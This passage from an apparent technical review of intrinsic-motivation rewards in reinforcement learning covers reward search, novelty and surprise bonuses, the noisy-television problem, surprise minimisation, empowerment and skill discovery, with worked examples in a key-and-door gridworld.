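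Metoyer then froze the best finalist from each method and tested both on KeyCorridorS3R2, a task the search had not used. The agent has to find a key in a side room, unlock another door and pick up the object behind it, with several other doors along the way. The table gives mean scores for 20 new agents per reward and task. Every reward below the first row was added to the task reward.

| Reward | Key-and-door room | UnlockPickup | Key corridor (held out) |
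|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task reward alone | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed satiation reward | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The searched rewards clearly transferred to the held-out task, where all 20 agents with the CMA-ES reward scored higher than every agent with the novelty bonus. However, the selection scores did little to predict how well each reward would transfer. The two searched rewards were statistically indistinguishable on the tasks used to select them, but one did much better than the other in the corridor.

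The satiation reward from *Satisfied, Not Solving* has three needs, for new views, pickups and doors. In the corridor, Metoyer restricted the pickup need to keys and the door need to opening the door that was locked at the start. All three needs also refill, while the searched reward rewards only one door per episode. Metoyer suggests that agents with the searched reward had already received this reward for an ordinary door before they reached the locked one, but did not test this explanation. If it is right, the search could not have avoided the problem, because the only door in its two training tasks was the one that mattered.

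The choice of P also changes whether the CMA-ES reward or the satiation reward scores higher in the table. With equal weight on the two training tasks, the CMA-ES reward averages 0.593 and the satiation reward 0.488. With equal weight on all three tasks, the satiation reward leads by 0.581 to 0.548, although it uses events that Metoyer had adapted to the third task.

The result on the held-out task, with 20 agents per reward, is strong evidence that the searched reward helps this learner on that task, and it rules out the reward being useful only on the tasks Metoyer used to select it. But even if the held-out task had been chosen at random, one success in one attempt would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a reward that helps on as few as 5% of tasks. Metoyer instead chose it from four candidates because the baselines did neither too well nor too badly on it, which makes sense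 for detecting a difference but not for estimating how often rewards transfer. The corridor also shares a simulator, a key and a locked door with the training tasks.

### Failures that selection cannot remove

Metoyer retrained agents on the CMA-ES reward in the key-and-door room with the free reset action, which empties every need. Their mean score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, well below the 0.286 that other agents had achieved with the task reward alone. The agents mostly failed to learn the task, and their behaviour stayed close to random. Late in training they used the reset action on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random, so they were not overusing it.

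The search couldn't have prevented this. During selection, the action that later became the reset did nothing, so a reward that a reset could exploit scored the same as an otherwise identical reward that it could not. In the formula, the score is an average over P, and an environment with probability zero adds nothing to it. Selection can therefore remove only those failures that occur in the selection environments. (Inverse reward design, a method for inferring what a designer wants from the reward they wrote, starts from the same limitation.)

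A reward can also be selected despite rare failures. If 1% of the selection environments had included a working reset, a drop of 0.693 in those environments would have lowered the reward's average score by about 0.007. The finalists' scores changed by much more than that when Metoyer changed only the random seeds.

Metoyer recommends including in the search any exploit the designer can anticipate, and selecting on tasks that differ in structure. That would lower the scores of vulnerable rewards, but the search can find a resistant reward only if the candidates include one, as they do here. A reset on the first step yields 0.25 times the sum of the four weights, or 0.64 for the selected reward. It would yield nothing with weights of 0.5 each for pickups and doors, −1 for drops and 0 for new views. Metoyer did not run a search with the reset included, so it is unknown whether agents would learn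 well from such a reward.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* suggests that a designer could not have caught the problem by working out the best policy under the reward. Its three needs start at 0.5 with a weight of 1 each, so relieving them can yield at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 per episode, however often the agent resets them. An agent that never solves the task can't earn more than that. On each of 200 layouts, Metoyer found a way to solve the room that earned at least 1.46, including the task reward. The best policy under this reward uses the reset once or twice but still goes on to the goal.

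In training, however, only 2 of 80 agents learned to solve the room with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents with the reset earned about 0.7 per episode. In an easier version of the key corridor, adding the reset reduced the number of successful agents from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20. Metoyer's untested explanation is that even random behaviour includes enough resets to keep the needs low and collect nearly all of the 0.75. The agent then has little left to gain except the goal reward, which it rarely encounters among many small rewards for relief. A substitute reward is useful because the learner is limited, but those limits also produced a failure that an analysis of the best policy would have missed.

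The same study tested a penalty for each reset, with 20 agents at each penalty level. One agent solved the room with no penalty, 3 did with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 did with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 would succeed at 0.1, because agents would keep using the reset after it had stopped being worthwhile.

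## Rewards for novelty, surprise and coverage

Metoyer had tasks on which to test each candidate reward. A designer without such tasks has to write a reward by hand, and many designers start by assuming that unfamiliar situations are worth visiting. Several formulas express this assumption, but they define "unfamiliar" differently and so lead agents to behave differently.

### Counting visits

The simplest method counts how often the agent has been in each state. On the Nth visit, the agent receives

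bonus = β / √N

where β sets the size of the bonus. Some versions count combinations of state and action instead. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an average falls in proportion to 1/√N as observations accumulate. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent has the least evidence. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe an earlier algorithm that used this bonus and came with a proven limit on how far the agent could fall short of the best policy.

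In the key-and-door room, suppose that β is 1 and that a state consists of the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. Partway through training, the counts might look like this:

| State | Visits so far, including this one | Bonus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start square, no key | 400 | 0.05 |
| Beside the door, no key | 25 | 0.20 |
| Beside the door, with the key | 4 | 0.50 |
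| First square beyond the door | 1 | 1.00 |

The agent earns more reward by taking the key to the door than by staying near the start. It would collect a total of about 18.6 from visiting a single state 100 times, compared with 100 from visiting 100 different states once each.

Including the key in the state gives the agent a hint about the task, as in Forbes and colleagues' count bonus. If the agent counted positions alone, the second and third rows would merge, and picking up the key would earn nothing.

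Counting also breaks down when the agent sees the world through a camera, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derived from a density model, a model that assigns each image a probability based on the images so far. Let ρ be an image's probability before the agent sees it once more, and ρ′ its probability afterwards. Then

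pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the model records frequencies and an image made up 2 of the first 100, then ρ = 2/100 and ρ′ = 3/101, and the formula gives exactly 2. If seeing an image once raises its probability only from 0.02 to 0.0202, the pseudo-count is about 98. Because the model's estimate changed so little, the agent treats the image as familiar even if it has never seen that exact image before. With this bonus, an agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

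### Prediction error and the noisy television

Instead of counting, an agent can learn a model of what its actions do and earn a reward whenever the model is wrong:

reward = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current observation, a the action and x′ the next observation. The function φ condenses an observation into a list of numbers, f is the model's prediction of φ(x′), and the reward is the squared distance between f and φ(x′). The agent trains f on its own experience, so the reward is high for events that the agent can't yet predict and fades as its predictions improve, as in Barto and Şimşek's playroom.

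Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone and let the return continue past the end of each episode, so dying was just another transition. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. With the same change in the key-and-door room, reaching the goal would no longer cut off all future reward, but it would still send the agent back to familiar squares.

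Random events cause a more serious problem. Suppose the model gives a probability p to each outcome, and the reward is the surprisal, −log p, of the outcome that occurs. If P stands for the true probabilities, the average reward is

H(P) + KL(P ‖ p)

The first term is the entropy of the outcome, the uncertainty that remains even when the true probabilities are known. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Learning can reduce only the second term. A door that always opens therefore earns nothing once the agent has learned how it works. But a television that shows one of 100 images at random has an entropy of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so each change of channel earns 6.6 bits on average, however long the agent has been watching.

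Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, and *BAMDP Shaping* classes it as reward hacking. The designer wants to reward the second term but can't compute it without knowing P. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines surprise as this second term, but one of its two approximations is surprisal, which includes the entropy again.

Burda and colleagues tested the problem in a nine-room 3D maze. The agent started in one room and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the room furthest away. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

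One of the two versions they tested used features that were supposed to resist noise. These features come from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. This training encourages φ to keep what the agent can affect and discard the rest, so it could filter out leaves moving in the wind. But Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) note in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* that the method fails when the agent has a remote control, because the noise then depends on the agent's actions.

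The same problem can occur without a television. In Montezuma's Revenge, researchers often make the game randomly repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found that an agent with a prediction-error bonus went back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it couldn't predict which room it would be in next. Deterministic environments can also cause the problem if the model is too weak to predict them. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, give the example of a robot arm with a bunch of keys. Each key's movement follows the laws of physics, but it is so hard to predict that the robot might play with the keys indefinitely.

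### Rewards designed to ignore noise

Random network distillation removes the randomness from the prediction problem. It uses a target network f, whose random parameters never change, and a predictor f̂, which learns to copy the target's output on the observations the agent has seen:

reward = ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖²

The only input is the new observation. The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so the predictor can learn the correct output even if the observation itself was unpredictable. The agent therefore soon stops earning much reward for watching a television that shows a few preset images. However, *BAMDP Shaping* points out that a television with an endless supply of new images could still keep the agent watching forever.

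This reward favours rare observations, whether or not they lead to progress. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or passing between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

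The same game has a harder version of the key-and-door problem. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The final room is behind two doors, so the agent must save two keys for them by leaving two easier doors shut. Opening an easy door gives an immediate reward, and the agent rarely found the better plan. A novelty bonus can reward the agent for opening a door without rewarding it enough for saving the key.

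The distillation error can also be an inconsistent measure of novelty. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to correct this by drawing the target outputs from a normal distribution. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for states that look alike.

Pathak and colleagues instead trained five models of the environment, each with different initial parameters and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

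reward = average over models of ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

where f̄ is the average prediction. This needs only the current observation and a proposed action, so the agent can compute it before acting. In unfamiliar situations the models disagree. With a random outcome, they should all learn to predict the same average, so the reward fades even though each prediction remains wrong.

Information gain goes further and measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

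reward = KL(beliefs after the observation ‖ beliefs before it)

An information-gain reward is computed from the observation and a probability distribution over possible models of the world. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a key fits a door, trying the key yields 1 bit of information, and trying it again yields none. Similarly, an agent that already knows a television shows random images gains no information from another image, however surprising.

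To compare these rewards, suppose the room has a switch that turns a light on or off at random. The table shows the expected reward for one more press, with off coded as 0 and on as 1, β = 1, and ideal statistical models. The rewards have different units, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Reward | After 100 presses | After 10,000 presses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
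| Count bonus | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.007 | 0.00007 |

Disagreement and information gain fall 100-fold, while the count bonus falls only 10-fold. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N can guarantee near-optimal exploration. An agent with such a bonus may lose its incentive to retry a good action after bad luck early on. Bellemare and colleagues showed that information gain can't exceed 1 divided by the pseudo-count, so it has the same weakness.

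### How well the corrections work

Pathak and colleagues tested disagreement on images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With enough data, disagreement fell almost to zero for both, but prediction error stayed higher for the 1s. In Burda and colleagues' maze, disagreement did about as well as prediction error when the television was absent and better when it was present.

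But even ideal models need many observations before their predictions agree. Their disagreement is roughly the variance of the noise divided by the number of observations, so if one source has 100 times the variance of another, the agent must observe it 100 times as often before the reward is equally small. Real neural networks introduce further errors. When Pathak and colleagues replaced the five models with one network that estimated its uncertainty by randomly switching off some of its units, the agents did worse in Atari games with random action repeats.

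Exact information gain is usually impossible to compute for large neural networks, because it requires a distribution over all their parameters. Information gain also depends on which explanations the agent considers. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) observe that someone who doesn't know a television shows only noise could keep watching it for hidden messages.

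Learning progress, the fall in prediction error after new experience, is an alternative reward that takes less computation. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a robot that chose the activities in which its predictions were improving fastest. Predictions of pure noise don't keep improving, so noise gives no lasting reward. With large networks, however, measuring small improvements reliably takes a lot of computation.

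Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained a network to predict both the next observation and the size of its own unavoidable error. They subtracted the predicted unavoidable error from the actual squared error, which leaves a reward for what the agent can still learn. In grids of four and six rooms with a television that the agent could control, agents with this correction explored widely, while ordinary prediction-error agents did not. But if the network treats something difficult but learnable as noise, the agent loses the reward for investigating it.

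In *Variational State Encoding as Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Klissarov, Islam and colleagues (2019) tested a rough substitute for information gain in the 8×8 key-and-door room. Their network encodes each view as a probability distribution over hidden variables, and the reward is the divergence of this distribution from a fixed one. This reward beat prediction error in the room and held up better as they made the environment more random. Because the comparison distribution is fixed, the reward measures how unusual a view's encoding is rather than how much the agent learns from the view. The reward was highest in hallways, within sight of the door and near the goal, and Klissarov and colleagues suggest that this overlap with useful places may explain the reward's performance.

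A reward that ignores noise may still not produce varied behaviour. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, Hadi reports simulations of a zebrafish held in place so that swimming has no visible effect. Real fish alternate between trying to swim and giving up. Agents with prediction-error, disagreement, learning-progress or distillation rewards settled into one behaviour, such as constantly swimming at full power. Keller, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reproduced the alternation with a reward that compared the new surroundings with a model the agent had learned in a natural habitat. This reward builds in more knowledge than the others about what is normal for the animal.

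### Covering all states evenly

A designer can also reward coverage directly. If d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, the entropy of its visited states is

H = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

and the corresponding reward for entering state s is −log d(s), with d estimated from the states the agent has visited so far. The agent earns most by spreading its time evenly. Suppose the room has 12 squares on each side of the door. An agent that divides its time equally among the near squares has an entropy of log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. Opening the door and using all 24 squares raises this to 4.6 bits.

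Unlike a count bonus, this reward doesn't fade once everything is familiar. An agent trained on it alone would spend only 1/24 of its time on the goal square, even if the task were to stay there. Noise can also distract the agent. If the state includes the picture on a television with 100 equally likely images, standing in front of the screen gives 6.6 bits, more than exploring both sides of the room.

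### Keeping the world predictable

Some researchers start from the opposite assumption. Living things survive by keeping conditions such as temperature and food supply within narrow limits, so a useful agent might be one that avoids surprise. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reversed the sign of the reward:

reward = log p(s)

Here p is the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be in state s, based on the current episode. The agent gets more reward in states that resemble those it has already visited.

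In the key-and-door room, the best policy under a reward for avoiding surprise is to stand still. Researchers call this the dark-room problem, after the idea that an agent avoiding surprise would shut itself in a dark room. But the key-and-door room is unusual because nothing happens unless the agent acts. In Tetris, pieces keep falling and fill the board in ever-changing patterns unless the player clears them. Berseth and colleagues' surprise-avoiding agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly without any task reward, while novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied piles of blocks. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge when rewarded for avoiding surprise, whereas novelty-seeking versions jumped off.

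Berseth and colleagues distinguished static from unstable environments by comparing the state entropy of a random agent with that of a novelty-seeking agent and a surprise-minimising one. A random agent already has low entropy in a static environment, so only novelty-seeking changes it much. In an unstable environment the random agent's entropy is high, and minimising surprise makes the larger difference. The two agents' differences from the random agent summed to −10.4 for Tetris, where the minimiser had the larger effect, and +14.3 for the Atari game Berzerk, where the novelty-seeker did.

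Avoiding surprise can require exploration. In one environment, enemies chased the agent, and a safe room lay beyond doors that moved between episodes. Searching for the doors meant more surprise at first but much less later. The agent found the safe room only when Berseth and colleagues added a count bonus. The two rewards can work together because the count bonus compares a state with all past experience, while the reward for avoiding surprise depends only on the current episode.

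### Choosing between more and less surprise

If the designer doesn't know which kind of environment the agent will face, the agent can try both. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, had their agent choose at the start of each episode whether to maximise or minimise surprise. A bandit algorithm, which learns which of several options pays best, made the choice using the score

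|H − H_random| / H_random

H is the entropy of the states the agent visits in that episode, and H_random is the same entropy for a random agent. The score is high when the agent raises or lowers the entropy a lot, which Hugessen and colleagues take as a sign of control.

In a static maze, the method chose to maximise surprise and found the goal. In Tetris, it chose to minimise surprise and survived. It also chose to minimise surprise on a large map of randomly moving butterflies, where catching them makes the scene more predictable, and it caught more than half of them. On a small map, however, even a random agent caught most of the butterflies. Avoiding them changed the entropy about as much as catching them did, and the method settled on maximising surprise.

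In the key-and-door room, the score depends heavily on the random agent. If that agent spreads its time evenly over the 12 near squares, its entropy is 3.6 bits. Standing still lowers this to 0, for a score of 1, while covering both sides raises it to 4.6, for a score of only 0.28, so the bandit would choose to stand still. The method assumes that the behaviour with the largest effect on entropy is the useful one. But in the simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, agents trained on the game score had about the same entropy as random ones, so entropy gave little guidance.

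### Path entropy as the only objective

Other researchers propose that variety isn't just a means to find rewards but the whole aim of behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, call this the maximum occupancy principle. An agent following it maximises the variety of the sequences of actions and states ahead of it:

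V = E[ Σ γᵗ ( H(action | state) + α H(next state | state, action) ) ]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choices are, the second measures how uncertain their results are, and α is the weight on the second.

This objective can produce purposeful behaviour. Suppose a robot has four equally good actions at each step, all with predictable results, so choosing at random earns 2 bits per step. With γ = 0.9, doing so forever is worth 20 bits, but if the battery will die after ten steps, it is worth only about 13. Going straight to a charger takes three steps and earns no bits on the way, because the robot's actions are fixed. If the robot can then run indefinitely, this plan is worth 0.9³ × 20 ≈ 14.6 bits, so the robot goes to the charger without any specific reward for charging.

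Moreno-Bote and colleagues give several arguments for making path entropy the sole objective. Any list of ordinary rewards needs arbitrary weights, and if a higher goal sets those weights, something must explain that goal too. A single permanent objective avoids this regress, and thirst and hunger become temporary means of pursuing it. Agents that maximise a fixed reward also tend to settle into one routine, while animals keep varying their behaviour. In simulation, a four-legged robot rewarded for speed learned only to run to the right, but one that maximised path entropy walked, jumped and turned. Path entropy is also additive, meaning that the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies of its parts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that it is the only measure of occupancy with this property and a few other natural ones.

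The additivity result supports using entropy to measure variety, but it doesn't establish that an agent should maximise variety. The regress argument would support any single objective equally well. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains that the principle inverts the usual view that curiosity evolved to serve reward. But Singh and colleagues' evolutionary account, in which exploring became rewarding because it helped animals reproduce, also predicts that animals will explore when they have enough food, so the evidence from animals fits both views.

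The objective may not help a designer who has a specific task in mind. If the same seven actions are available everywhere in the key-and-door room and their results are certain, acting at random already earns the maximum reward of log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits per step. Fetching the key adds no reward, and if reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent earns more by avoiding the goal.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues acknowledge a version of the noisy-television problem, in which a gambler never leaves a giant roulette table because it offers so many possible bets. A positive α makes this worse by also rewarding random results. They consider α = 1 natural, although some studies set it to 0. A negative α roughly gives empowerment, which favours actions with predictable effects. The designer's choice of α can therefore make an agent seek randomness or avoid it.

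## Rewards for control over outcomes

An agent watching a television that changes channel at random sees plenty of variety but has no influence over it. With a working remote control, it could choose what appears. A designer might therefore assume that the ability to reliably bring about many different outcomes, rather than just see them, is useful whatever the task turns out to be.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed empowerment as a measure of this ability. They had noticed that people seek money, chimpanzees seek status, and good Othello players prefer positions with more legal moves. All three help with many purposes, so it makes sense to pursue them before knowing which purpose will matter.

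### Options as information

Klyubin and colleagues treat the environment as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing its actions and receives it through its sensors some steps later. If it can bring about two outcomes that its sensors always tell apart, it can send one bit. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information the agent could send:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

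A is a sequence of n actions starting in state s, S′ is the sensor reading after the last action, and p(a) is the probability of each sequence. The mutual information I is the variety of the readings, H(S′), minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, H(S′ | A). For the television with 100 random images, this is 6.6 − 6.6 = 0 bits. For a remote control with a button for each of 100 channels, it is 6.6 − 0 = 6.6 bits. Noise alone therefore gives no reward, but a television that the agent can control still does.

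Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show why the formula needs the maximum. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. If the agent picks actions uniformly, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. If it picks the last action half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit, which matches the two possible outcomes. Because of the maximum, empowerment depends on the state, the environment and the available actions, but not on the agent's current policy. The mutual information under that policy is only a lower bound on empowerment, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. An agent maximises empowerment by moving to states where the capacity is high.

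In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe the measure as local, universal and task-independent. It is local because the agent only needs to know what its actions do nearby, universal because the same formula applies to any agent with sensors and actions, and task-independent because it refers to no goal. They also note that it isn't designed for exploration, since an agent that already has many options has no reason to look for anything new.

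### From grid squares to goals

When every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply log₂ of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and distinguish. Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports which square it is on. Its empowerment over one step is then:

| Position | Squares within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Open area | 5 | 2.3 bits |
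| Corner | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Trap with no way out | 1 | 0 bits |

In the corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put. An agent rewarded for its empowerment would leave the corner and avoid the trap.

Klyubin and colleagues also computed empowerment over ten steps in a 10×10 maze. Squares with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the other squares. Such squares are good places to wait if the goal is equally likely to appear on any square and the agent should reach it quickly. The definition of empowerment includes no prior over tasks, but a uniform prior over goal squares is one under which it works well.

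Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly these conditions in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, training agents on empowerment in a gridworld and then fine-tuning them for every possible goal square. With REINFORCE, a simple policy-learning algorithm, the pre-trained agents needed less experience than agents that started from scratch. The gains were smaller with more advanced algorithms, and there was no clear gain with PPO. A proxy that helps a weak learner may do little for a stronger one, as with the limited planners that Sorg and colleagues studied.

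### Balancing a pole without a reward for balancing

The best-known result about empowerment comes from a standard control problem in which an agent must balance a pole hinged on top of a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. Designers usually reward the agent for keeping the pole upright, but Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, gave no such reward. Their agent kept the pole balanced by choosing, at each step, the push that led to the state with more empowerment over the following ten steps. They calculated empowerment from all 1,024 (2¹⁰) sequences of ten pushes, with the pole's angle as the only sensor reading.

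Near the upright position, different sequences of pushes leave the pole at different angles. Beyond a critical angle, the pole falls whatever the agent does, so every sequence leads to the same reading and empowerment is 0. The agent therefore has to keep the pole up to have any influence over its angle.

A pole that leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical scores up to 0.07 bits higher than an upright one. But the agent can't reach those states through its own pushes, so in practice it balances the pole.

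Jung and colleagues extended the method to other physical systems. One agent controlled a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in a single movement. The agent swung it back and forth, brought it upright and held it there, almost as a controller optimised for that task would.

In another experiment, the agent had to learn how the pendulum worked, and it received a bonus for actions whose effects were uncertain. It settled into balancing the pendulum after 3 episodes. RMAX, a standard method that received an explicit reward for balancing, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, although its final performance was somewhat better. The two agents also used different kinds of model, so empowerment alone doesn't explain the difference in speed.

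Jung and colleagues explain that all their tasks are about survival, where success means keeping the system going and failure means losing control of it. Whoever writes the simulation partly decides whether failure means losing control. In their bicycle task, a bicycle that tilts by more than 12 degrees stays down forever, so its empowerment drops to 0. If the rider could pick it up again, falling over would reduce empowerment much less.

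### Choices inside a universal measure

The formula is the same for every agent, but the designer still has to decide what the agent's sensors report, which actions it has and how far ahead it looks. These decisions can determine which behaviour the agent prefers.

Klyubin and colleagues showed the effect of sensors by putting a box on an otherwise empty grid. The table gives the agent's empowerment over five steps.

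| Box | What the sensors report | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in place | Agent's position, with or without the box's | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box |
| Pushable | Agent's position only | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Pushable | Positions of agent and box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

The agent can do the same things in the last two rows, but it has a reason to approach the box only in the last row. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds a term to the formula that explicitly selects which parts of the state the agent seeks to control. In the cart-pole experiment, the designers selected the pole's angle. If they had included the cart's position, the agent would have kept some empowerment after the pole fell, because it could still move the cart.

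The set of actions can also contain knowledge of the task. Jung and colleagues' hardest system was a two-link robot that swings from a bar like a gymnast and can only apply force at the hips. Full force in either direction is enough to swing it up but not to hold a handstand, so they added a balancing action based on the robot's physics near the handstand. The agent chose the handstand without any reward for it, but they had given it an action useful only there.

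In the room with the key, picking up the key raises the agent's empowerment only at intermediate time horizons. Suppose again that there are 12 squares on each side of the door, and that the sensor measures only the agent's position. If the horizon is too short to get through the door, the agent can't reach the far side even with the key. If the horizon is long enough to fetch the key, open the door and reach any of the 24 squares, empowerment is log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits whether or not the agent already has the key.

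Schneider and colleagues found the same flattening in their gridworld, where 32-step empowerment was nearly uniform. They replaced the single horizon with a weighted sum over many horizons, in which each extra step counts for 5% less. The results depended much less on this weighting than on the choice of a single horizon.

Powerful sensors can also make empowerment the same in every state. If the agent's sensors record every action it takes, each action sequence produces a different reading. With seven actions and ten steps, empowerment is then 10 × log₂ 7 ≈ 28 bits everywhere, even in a trap. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that knows everything and can do everything has no reason to prefer one state to another.

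### Learning distinguishable skills

Five actions over ten steps already give almost 10 million sequences, so calculating empowerment exactly soon becomes impractical. A related approach, skill discovery, trains a smaller set of behaviours that lead to different places. Each skill has a label z, which the policy receives as an extra input. The training objective is

I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

The first term is high when the agent uses many skills equally often. The second is low when the states it visits reveal which skill it is using.

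*ELSIM* (2020) describes the usual training loop. The agent draws a label at random and follows the corresponding policy. A second network, the discriminator, learns to infer the label from the states that result. The agent then earns

reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label, and p is the probability of drawing it. Some versions leave out the second term, which is constant if all labels are equally likely. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information.

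With four equally likely skills, a discriminator that can't distinguish them gives each label a probability of 0.25, and the reward is 0. If the skills take the agent to four different corners of the room, the discriminator can learn to identify each one with certainty, and the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. But an agent that stays where it is and faces a different direction for each skill also earns 2 bits, because the reward counts any difference the discriminator can detect, even one that would never matter to a task. Once the agent earns the full 2 bits, fetching the key can't increase its reward.

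More labels raise this ceiling but don't make the differences meaningful. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that in continuous environments with little noise, mutual information can grow without limit while the behaviour remains trivial. In one of their experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, the discriminator learned to identify skills from tiny perturbations. Ji and colleagues therefore also judged their agents by other measures, such as how close the robot got to a ball.

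Learning skills doesn't by itself lead an agent to states with high empowerment, so Ji and colleagues added a second policy to reach them. Its reward is the average skill reward from a given starting state, which estimates the empowerment there. The second policy therefore learns to reach states that are good starting points for many skills.

When Ji and colleagues measured control over all 42 variables describing the robot and the ball, the robot went to the middle of the arena, away from the walls. When they measured control over the ball's position alone, the robot went to the ball and learned skills for kicking it in different directions. By choosing which variables to measure, they had described much of a football task.

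They also tested the method in Crafter, a survival game. After a billion steps, the agents gathered materials, made tools and fought off enemies. They unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best previously reported method based on intrinsic exploration. Agents rewarded only for staying alive didn't learn the more complex crafting.

Here Ji and colleagues counted only control over the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over health would include the ability to lower it. This choice probably also helped the agents' scores, since many of the achievements involve collecting or making items.

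### The best start against the worst reward

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analysed how well such skills prepare an agent for an unknown task. It assumed a finite number of states, perfect maximisation of mutual information, and task rewards that depend only on the state. It described each policy by its state distribution ρ(s), the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state.

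Each skill that maximises mutual information is the best policy for some reward. But except in special cases, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, while the number of policies that are best for some reward can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are at most 10 distinct skills but up to about a million such policies. Adding labels beyond the maximum number of distinct skills only produces duplicates. A designer who picks the best existing skill for each new task will therefore often get a poor policy.

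The skills are more useful as a starting point for further learning. Imagine that the designer chooses a starting distribution ρ, and an opponent who knows ρ then chooses the task reward r that makes things hardest. The agent moves to a new distribution ρ*, which it chooses to minimise

regret + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)

The regret is the reward the agent loses by not having the best distribution for r. The KL divergence penalises moving away from the starting distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the ρ with the lowest worst-case sum of the two is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. An agent can produce this distribution by picking one of those skills at random and following it. For this ρ, the worst-case sum equals the mutual information.

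This is because maximising mutual information also minimises the distance from the average to the most distant skill. Suppose an agent can spend all its time in any one of four places, and travel takes no time. There is one skill for each place, and their average is 25% of the time in each. If the opponent puts a large reward in one place, the distance from the average to staying there full-time is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For an agent that started with 70% of its time in one place and 10% in each of the others, the distance could be log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, if the reward were in one of the 10% places.

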